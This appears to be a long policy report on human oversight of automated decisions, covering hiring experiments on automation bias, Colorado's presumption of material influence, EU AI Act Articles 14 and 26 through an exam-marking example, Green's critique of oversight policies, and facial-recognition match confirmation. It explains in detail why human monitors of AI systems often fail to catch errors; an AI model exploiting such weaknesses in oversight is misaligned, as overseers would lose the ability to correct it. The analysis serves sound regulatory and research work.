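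Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the nationality bias. The generic system, which strongly favoured men, led the professionals to favour men and to discriminate against Italians. Neither system suppressed personal bias, since the professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as with none.

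Yet even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The grades still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics, but most of the choice depended on something else.

In this experiment, only changing the system reduced discrimination, and it reduced only gender bias. The warning did not make people follow the generic system less than the fair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing the employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear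 guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and showing decision-makers data about their own performance and biases. These are sensible responses to the complaints, but the experiment did not test them.

### Participants who followed it almost exactly

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The researchers, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had usable data from 528 participants, most of whom had little or no hiring experience.

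In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. All five candidates were men, and four were qualified. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group to which the researchers had assigned the participant. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to catch participants who weren't reading. Names and memberships of student or heritage associations signalled each candidate's race. The researchers generated the work histories with a language model, had other people rate them, and kept the four most similar for each job, so participants had no good reason to prefer either racial group. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by one candidate.

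Each participant did four rounds. The first had no recommendations. The others came in random order, with a neutral system that recommended one candidate from each group, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models ranked White candidates at the top for the same jobs, and in some groups they reversed the direction. The severe system recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. The results for eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, were:

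| Recommendations | System favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People given neutral advice or none treated the groups equally. Those given biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly, except when the advice was extreme, when their choices were about ten points less biased than the advice. The results for eight low-paid jobs were similar. White candidates were favoured in 85% of choices when the system recommended only White candidates, and in 14% when it recommended only the others. The effects of severe bias were statistically significant in every comparison with neutral or no advice, but some of the effects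 of moderate bias were not.

Doubting the system did little to protect participants from its influence. Wilson and colleagues report that when the system recommended only candidates who were not White for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

The researchers also tried a remedy that many employers already use in training, the implicit association test, which here measured how quickly people link race with high or low status. Half the participants took it before choosing candidates and half afterwards. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. The evidence is thin, though Wilson and colleagues present it as promising. None of the separate comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' scores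 on the test did not predict their choices. The shift was also between well-paid and low-paid jobs overall, which is different from resisting the system's recommendations. An employer would be unwise to rely on such a test to protect candidates from a biased tool.

A neutral system avoided the problem, which is consistent with the Commission's finding that the fair system reduced gender bias. In both experiments, correcting the recommendations helped more than anything the researchers told or asked the reviewers.

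### Why one group resisted and the other did not

Biased advice moved people's choices towards the bias in both experiments, but the size of the effect differed, most likely because of the candidates. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the four serious candidates equally good, so a recommendation broke a tie and following it seemed to have no downside. The applicants in the Commission's study differed visibly in age, education, income and interview score. The professionals had also already written down what they valued, which gave them grounds to disagree with a recommendation.

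The two groups also saw different advice. The Commission's professionals saw a grade for each characteristic and a warning about the generic system, so they could object to something specific. The American participants saw a recommendation and were told, as a cover story, that the study was about whether AI advice matched human choices and saved time. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because the professionals followed the fair system no more closely than the generic one. Time pressure probably contributed. Four minutes for five CVs is about as long as recruiters are thought to spend, and short enough to make a ready-made answer welcome. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because someone had chosen the unqualified candidate, so some participants were clearly not reading closely.

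Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. Early screening at a company like the hotel group looks more like the American task, because recruiters have many similar applications, little time and a colour rating without reasons. A panel choosing between three finalists it has interviewed looks more like the Commission's task. If these comparisons hold, advice has the most influence at the stage where employers mainly use the tools.

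Both experiments differed from real hiring. The American participants were not recruiters and would never work with the people they chose. The Commission's participants were professionals, but they were choosing people for their skill at adding up numbers, an unusual job requirement, and had no manager, colleagues or rejected candidates to answer to. Recruiters may look harder at candidates when they have to defend their choices, but those with hundreds of files left to read may look less hard than anyone in either study. Both experiments also showed participants every candidate, so neither could capture the ICO's finding that managers may never open the low-scoring files.

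### Colorado presumes that a score had an effect

If people follow a score more than they realise, asking them whether it influenced them won't give a reliable answer. Colorado's rules assume that it did. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including hiring. It protects job applicants who live in the state and anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado.

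Colorado's act applies only if the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the international law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that the act has no general exception for human review. Having a recruiter genuinely examine every file takes a British employer outside Articles 22A to 22D, but a Colorado employer that does this still has to ask whether the score affected the recruiter's decision.

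The Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's office, proposed rules in August, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for public comment on the meaning of material influence. The October draft presumed material influence if the decision-maker saw the tool's result and the decision matched it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The department adopted the final wording on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a post by a recruiting consultant, quotes the central passages. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

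The employer can rebut the presumption under Rule 6.3 with evidence about how the person decided. Staney lists these kinds:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- The decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do this.
- The decision-maker had the authority to carry out an independent review.
- The decision-maker had expertise in the subject.
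- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rule's hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

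These requirements are stricter than California's, where the reviewer may corroborate a dismissal with the system's own data. How much stricter they are depends on what counts as "other" information. Because a CV is an input to the tool and not its output, a reviewer might well meet the requirement just by reading it.

Under the rules, a tool can also count as influential because it filters or narrows what the decision-maker considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The law firm's example is a manager who mainly interviews the candidates whom a tool has ranked highest, which is close to the ICO's green, amber and red case. If the hotel group were hiring in Colorado as well as in the UK, its rejected applicants would be in these positions:

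| Rejected applicant | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Red, rejected after a three-second glance | Automated decision, so the safeguards apply | Presumed influence, and the employer has nothing to rebut it with |
| Green, rejected after the manager read the answers | Human decision, so the safeguards do not apply | Presumed influence, unless the employer can produce evidence of the review |

The red applicant has similar rights in both places. The green applicant is better off in Colorado if the manager kept no record, because the employer bears the consequences if it cannot show what the manager did.

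The two experiments suggest that an employer could produce the rebuttal evidence even when the scores had influenced its recruiters. Wilson and colleagues' participants had the full CVs and were free to choose, yet they copied the system's bias. An employer could argue that such recruiters had reviewed substantial information, although four minutes for five CVs might fail the test of reasonable time. Evidence that recruiters' decisions were inconsistent with the scores is weaker still. The Commission's professionals constantly departed from the advice, and the discriminatory system still turned their preference for women into one for men. The comparison suggested earlier for banks, in which the same officers decide similar files with and without the score, measures influence directly. The evidence Staney lists does not include such a comparison, but an employer that ran one and found little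 difference would have a much better case than one that relied on a training certificate.

If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, its tool is covered and it takes on several duties, but it has not broken the law. It must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool and send rejected applicants an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. Staney adds that a candidate who requests human review of the decision must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and that AI may not assist in the review. The employer has to offer this review only where it is commercially reasonable, but according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that declines on this ground must support its position with specific evidence.

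Many employers will probably find it easier to accept the duties than to rebut the presumption. To rebut it for all 940 rejected applicants, the hotel group would need someone to read the 700 unopened files, which would take 70 hours, and would have to record every review. If it treats the tool as covered, it can send most of the notices from a template. If 5% of the 940 then ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the reviews would take 47 hours. The presumption would then mainly ensure that candidates learn about the score and can ask a person to look again, whether or not the first review was any good.

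Business groups consider the rules too broad. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to what the statute requires. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the new obligations taking effect, and complained that the department had not estimated the cost to businesses. That complaint is fair, since nobody knows how many rejected candidates will ask for a review. The Chamber's case against the presumption is weaker. Only the employer knows how its recruiters work, so a candidate who had to prove that a score mattered would nearly always fail.

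The state can't test any of this yet. The rules become final 20 days after publication. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement further. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask a federal court to block the act, and the attorney general may not enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

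## EU AI Act Article 14: the duty to make systems overseeable

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the company that built the AI system, whereas the British and Colorado hiring rules concern what a recruiter did with a score. The Act calls this company the provider and requires it to design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, the deployer, must then assign suitable people to oversee it. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, or in certain regulated products.

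Suppose a company sells a system that marks essays, and a secondary school buys it for the end-of-year history exam. The system reads 900 scripts and proposes a mark out of 100 for each, and the marks count towards the pupils' final grades. The company is the provider and the school is the deployer.

### Oversight as part of the product

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July, marks no changes to it. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. At the school, these tools are the screens where teachers see the marks. A marking system that sent results straight to pupils, with no way for teachers to see or change them, would breach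 paragraph 1 even if its marks were accurate.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If its instructions tell teachers to read the essays, it can foresee that some tired teachers won't, so the design arguably has to allow for that.

Under paragraph 2, oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, transparency and accuracy. So a provider can't sell an inaccurate marking system and leave teachers to make up for its errors.

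Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of an exam-marking system, for example, could program it to hold all marks until a teacher releases them, or could instruct the history department to re-mark a sample of 50 scripts. An instruction costs much less than a feature but is easier to ignore. The paragraph doesn't clearly state a preference for built-in measures.

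### Five things a teacher must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column shows one way the marking system could provide each. The Act does not prescribe these features.

| | The overseer must be able to | In the marking system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Notes on the kinds of essay it was tested on, and a view of marks by class and question |
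| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the proposed mark until the teacher has entered one |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A mark for each criterion, the passages behind it and the usual margin of error |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to change any mark or take a script out of automatic marking |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that holds back all unpublished marks |

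The "safe state" in (e) takes some thought even for a marking system. If a teacher presses stop while results are being published, 400 pupils might have their marks and 500 might not. A better design would publish all the marks at once, so that a stop could not leave only some pupils with results.

For (c), Spain's AESIA recommends plain language suited to each user, along with explanations of what would have changed the result. For example, a teacher might read that an essay would have gained six marks by discussing the second source. The teacher can check that explanation against the script more easily than a mark of 62 alone.

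Point (b) has the weakest wording. It only requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of a tendency to rely too much on the system, and people can be aware of a tendency without resisting it. After the students in Skitka's study were taught about automation errors, they still missed as many unannounced events as before. AESIA goes further than the text by linking (b) to its tests with planted errors, and it wants training to end with an assessment.

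### What the school has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the school, as deployer, must use the system as the instructions direct, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An office administrator who uploads the scripts has access to the marks but probably couldn't judge them. A newly qualified history teacher could judge them but would lack authority if the head of department had to agree to every change.

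The Act doesn't define "necessary support", but it would naturally include time. A school that gives four teachers four hours each to check 900 scripts leaves them just over a minute per script, which arguably isn't enough support. The school could reply that the Act sets no minimum time, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

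The school must also monitor the system. If the school has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger pupils' health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell pupils that it uses the system on them. A state school must check that the system is in the EU's database and may not use it if it isn't.

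The school must keep the system's logs for a period that suits their purpose, and for at least six months. For an exam in June, the six-month minimum ends in December. If a pupil loses a university place the following spring because of her history mark, the school may already have deleted the logs, so a school that took appeals seriously would keep them for longer.

### Being able to intervene and having to approve

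These duties generally don't require anyone to look at a particular essay before its mark takes effect. The provider must make intervention possible, and the school must assign people who can intervene. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a corrective human and permits a constitutive one. The article's last paragraph sets a stricter rule for certain face-recognition systems, forbidding deployers to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The article has no such rule for exam marks, loans or job applications.

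As far as Article 14 goes, the head of history could therefore watch the marks come in, check a sample and let the system publish the rest. This might take ten hours, compared with 225 hours to mark 900 essays by hand at 15 minutes each.

A monitor like this would quickly catch an error that affects a whole class. If the scanner cuts the last page off every script from one class of 30 and the class average drops from 64 to 45, the head of history would notice at once, perhaps sooner than a teacher reading the scripts one at a time. But if one pupil writes an unusual essay that deserves 68 and the system gives it 38, her class average falls by only one point, which looks like ordinary variation. If the head of history also re-marks 45 of the 900 scripts at random, hers has a 5% chance of being among them. Oversight can therefore fit Article 14 and still miss a large error in one pupil's mark.

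Two other rules can turn the ability to intervene into a duty to review. The first is that deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If these say that a teacher must read every essay before its mark is released, the school has to do it. The second is that oversight must match the risk, so a provider may have to require this review if its system's marks decide who graduates. AESIA treats approval of each action as the usual recommendation for high-risk uses. But schools buy marking systems to save teachers' time, so providers have a commercial reason to ask for less.

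The other rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. A final grade that decides whether a pupil graduates or gets into university probably affects her as significantly as a refused loan. If no teacher plays a real part in the grade, the school needs one of the article's exceptions. Contract and consent suit a state school badly, so it would probably need a law that authorises automated grading and provides safeguards. Under the two laws together, the position is roughly this:

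| What the system sends to the pupil | High-risk under the AI Act? | Can it go out with no one looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a practice essay that doesn't count | No | Yes |
| The mark for a weekly quiz worth 1% of the grade | Yes | Probably, if someone can intervene, because one quiz has little effect |
| The final exam mark | Yes | Only if a GDPR exception applies |

The quiz is a borderline case. Fifty quizzes make up half of the final grade, and a school that automated all of them could hardly argue that none of them mattered. The Court of Justice refused in the SCHUFA case to let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them, and a court might well take the same view of a grade split across fifty quizzes.

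### Adding a teacher does not change the category

The "high-risk" entries in the table follow the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and adding a person does not change that purpose. A system that only proposes grades for a teacher to confirm is therefore high-risk, just like one that awards them. So is a tool that recommends which course level a student should enter, even though staff can overrule it.

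A provider therefore gains nothing under the AI Act by adding a confirm button, but the school may still be tempted to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by pretending that teachers review the marks.

Providers can exempt a system that falls within a listed use if its role is minor enough. The Act allows this on four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else makes. The provider judges this itself, but cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's role is minor. The European Commission wants all four grounds read narrowly, and a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case does not count as preparatory.

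Several school tools qualify in the draft. One checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording, and another averages marks that pupils have already received. A third looks for teachers who suddenly mark one group of pupils lower than others for the same work and leaves a person to investigate.

In the third example, the teacher judges first and the software compares afterwards. Suppose a provider extended this so that the system also marked each essay itself, after the teacher, and flagged any gap of more than ten points. This system would probably be high-risk, because the exemption does not cover a system that proposes a new assessment. Yet the design protects the teacher's judgement better than most, since the teacher commits to a mark before seeing the machine's. The Act allows this design but does not treat the provider more lightly for choosing it.

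Schools can also change a system's category by using it differently. The Commission's draft gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress after each unit. If teachers are meant to use those reports when they set final grades, the assistant is high-risk. If a school took a tool sold only for practice and began counting its scores towards grades, the school could take on the provider's obligations, including the duty to build oversight into software it did not write.

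The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are still a draft. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that they were due on 2 February 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. By early December it did not appear to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

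### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It belongs to the same package as the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR but passed much faster. Duball reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and technical standards.

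A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The draft standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA described it as still under development in December 2025, and the preamble to the July 2026 law again cites late standards as a reason for the delay. Until the standard is ready, providers have no agreed way to show that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, but the amended Act requires it to issue others on how to apply the requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 26.

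The high-risk rules will cover a system put on the market before the new dates only once its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A state school that buys its marking system in autumn 2027 could use it for nearly three years without the protections of Article 14, and a private school could do so indefinitely if the design stayed much the same. Software companies update their products constantly, so how long older systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both schools throughout.

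### Green's case against oversight policies

Critics had doubts about this approach before the Act was final. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and ten of these concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, but stresses that supervisors have full discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green puts the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act in this group.

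Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to evade with a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and in most studies they overrode good advice and accepted bad advice. Green cites an exception, an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Policies that call for meaningful involvement mainly require that the reviewer be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. Reviewers in courts and welfare offices usually have the power to disagree already, and Green finds that this power seldom improves results. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers understand the system, but in some studies they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, people trusted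 advice more when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Automation bias makes it harder for reviewers to judge independently, and it persists after training.

The final text of Article 14(4) keeps all these elements. Points (a) and (c) cover understanding, (b) covers over-reliance, and (d) covers the power to disagree. Green's evidence therefore applies to the Act almost as directly as to the draft.

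The second objection is that oversight policies shield bad systems. A government that would not use an unreliable algorithm alone feels safe using it with a person overseeing it. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for its objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who followed the advice, although managers and vendors chose the system and decided how staff would use it. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS takes a similar view of systems that need constant correction.

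Green proposes a two-stage process called institutional oversight, rather than dropping human oversight or banning algorithms altogether. First, an agency would justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm, even with a human reviewer, if it violated fundamental rights or the evidence was missing. Second, the agency would publish the justification and wait for public review and approval before using the system.

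For the history exam, a state school or its ministry would have to explain why software should mark essays and show that teachers using this screen catch wrong marks. Parents, pupils and teachers would see the evidence before the first exam. This would delay the purchase. Ministries or groups of schools would have to run the study, because a small school could hardly do it alone.

### Which objections the Act answers

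Green finds that bans on "solely" automated decisions can be avoided by adding a token reviewer. The Act deals well with this problem, because under the Commission's draft, adding a person does not exempt a provider from the high-risk rules.

The Act also addresses part of the criticism that oversight shields bad systems. The marking system must meet the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management as well as Article 14, and oversight is mainly for the risks that remain. Green's survey treats human oversight as judging each prediction, while Article 14 also covers watching for anomalies and stopping the system. The evidence that people judge single predictions badly applies less to a head of history who notices that one class has lost 19 points.

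Article 14 places its duty on the provider and Article 26 places one on the school, but neither places a duty on the teacher who misses a wrong mark. An authority investigating the error would therefore have to look at the screen, the training and the support. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't directly regulate who pays compensation. The paper lists accountability among the reasons for having human overseers, since software can't be liable. Green fears this arrangement because the person made answerable may have had no say in choosing the system. Which view is right depends on whether courts and employers hold the organisation or the teacher responsible.

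Corrêa and colleagues also defend oversight as a source of empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a pupil who keeps doing badly and discovers that the pupil has an undiagnosed learning disability or has to look after siblings. The teacher can then extend deadlines or arrange support. No marking system would detect this from an essay. Article 14 permits such a conversation but does nothing to bring it about, and a head of history monitoring 900 marks on a dashboard is unlikely to have it.

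Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly delivers what they hope for. They note that overseers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, and that the Act has no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last. They think the Act's AI literacy requirement meets some of these objections, but the July 2026 amendments weakened that requirement. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. The stricter duty to assign trained and competent overseers still applies to high-risk systems under Article 26, but neither duty covers whether overseers have enough time.

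The objection that people can't oversee AI systems at all remains largely unanswered. Unlike most laws, the Act mentions automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, people who received a warning followed biased advice no less closely than fair advice.

The Act includes part of Green's first stage. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. They must send the results to the supervisory authority, but nobody has to approve them. The Act also doesn't require evidence that the oversight works.

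An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a draft, recommended getting that evidence by requiring randomised trials of human oversight as part of the checks on high-risk systems before sale. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also recommended against using any system in a form that showed biases oversight could not prevent. Article 14 does not require such trials, but they would be the most convincing way to show that a system can be "effectively overseen", because that depends on what people can do with it.

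The marking company could run such a test without much difficulty. A panel of senior examiners agrees on the correct grades for 100 essays. Half of a group of teachers, chosen at random, mark the essays alone, and the other half review the system's marks. Suppose the system alone misgrades 8 essays, teachers alone misgrade 11, and teachers reviewing the system's marks misgrade 10. Review would then have made the marks slightly worse than the system's own. The company could redesign the screen, perhaps by hiding the proposed mark at first, and test it again.

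If no redesign helps, Green's standard would probably keep the system out of state schools, because there would be no evidence that oversight works. Teachers would go back to marking alone, and 11 grades in 100 would be wrong instead of 8 or 10. Green could reply that a school may want a teacher to read an essay for reasons other than accuracy. Article 14 would leave the company to decide whether a review that adds errors still counts as effective oversight.

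## Facial recognition: the rule that two people must confirm a match

Article 14(5) is the AI Act's plainest rule reserving an action to humans. The rest of Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, but paragraph 5 forbids a deployer to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, it applies from December 2027.

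The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes remote biometric identification as recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. This includes scanning a stadium crowd for banned fans, but not unlocking a phone with its owner's face, which only checks that one person is who they claim to be.

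Suppose the stadium's cameras flag a man at the turnstile. A steward who compares the two pictures and agrees with the match still can't turn him away until a second steward confirms it. The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the second steward may see the first one's answer, though the word "separately" suggests not.

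### The exception for police and borders

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief can't waive it without such a law. Oddly, the stadium needs two people to confirm a match before it refuses a fan entry, while a police force with a national exemption might need only one before it arrests him.

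The rest of Article 14 still requires that officers in an exempted force be able to understand and override the system. The Act also forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" creates the same problem here as in GDPR Article 22, since one officer's glance at the screen might be enough to avoid the ban.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act is stricter about live systems than about searches of old recordings. The Act generally bans police from identifying people in real time in public places, with some exceptions. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, a judge or an independent authority should authorise each use that falls within an exception, normally beforehand. The judge approves the operation but never sees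 the individual matches.

### From a face to an alert

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is outside the EU and follows its own policy, but its live system works in the usual way. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on that policy, describes the steps. A camera captures the faces of people walking past. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with every face on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If no score reaches a preset threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. Otherwise, it sends officers an alert with the two pictures.

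The officers compare the pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy they will generally approach, but an alert must not automatically lead to a stop and is not enough on its own to justify an arrest. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past.

The reviewer's job is harder when police search old recordings. A detective submits a still from a security camera, and the software typically returns the most similar faces in a police database, ranked by similarity. The right person may not be in the database.

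### Why a rare error can still make most alerts wrong

The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's system in 2023. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The example below uses that rate, but its other numbers are invented. In one week, 60,000 people pass the cameras at each of two places, and the system recognises 80% of the wanted people among them.

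| | Shopping street | Railway station |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people who pass | 50 | 5 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 4 |
| False alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 20% | 71% |

The software works equally well in both places. If N people pass and w of them are wanted, it gives (N − w) × f false alerts and w × h correct ones, where f is the false-alert rate and h is the share of wanted people it recognises. When w is small enough compared with N, false alerts outnumber correct ones even if f is tiny. An officer at the station who has heard that the system makes one error in 6,000 faces may trust an alert that is probably wrong.

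Two real trials show a similar contrast in how often alerts were wrong. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months and received a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the Met's cameras. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports one false alert and over 170 arrests. The false-alert rate per face was almost the same in both trials, but the share of alerts that were false was far higher at the stations. The two forces may have used different watchlists and settings, so the difference may not be due entirely to the crowds.

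### How well people compare strangers' faces

People recognise friends easily, which may lead them to overrate how well they can compare strangers. Error rates of 15 to 20% are normal on a standard test with good, front-facing photographs, according to the review *Unfamiliar face recognition*. Checking identity for a living doesn't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and in a second test they did no better than students.

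Software can make the comparison harder, because it selects the people who look most like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues measured this with Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that nobody matched.

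| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who checked such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who always answered "nobody" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, without ever catching a fraud. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service made no difference to accuracy. White and colleagues therefore suggest selecting reviewers by testing them, which is a better guide to "necessary competence" than a job title.

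The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, which is the improvement that matters to someone facing a wrongful arrest. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked the right photograph as often as everyone else. The test was hard in that the adults' photographs were nearly ten years apart on average, but easy in that half the lists contained a match. Real matches are much rarer, and people overlook rare things more often. The software is also now old, and there were only seven examiners. In a separate test, however, 27 trained experts also did better, making 7% errors against about 15% for untrained students, according to Identity Week's *Study humans still trump machines on face recognition*.

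None of these participants saw a verdict on the screen, whereas an officer who receives an alert knows that the software has flagged the faces as a match. In an experiment that Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin published in 2020, volunteers rated how alike two faces were, some after seeing a label with an earlier verdict on the pair. The labels shifted ratings towards the verdict equally, whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. Volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they did without labels, but after a "match" label they needed less resemblance to call two faces the same.

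### What London's figures cover

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's early trials and published their findings in 2019. They could assess 42 alerts. Officers compared the pictures, dismissed 16 and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

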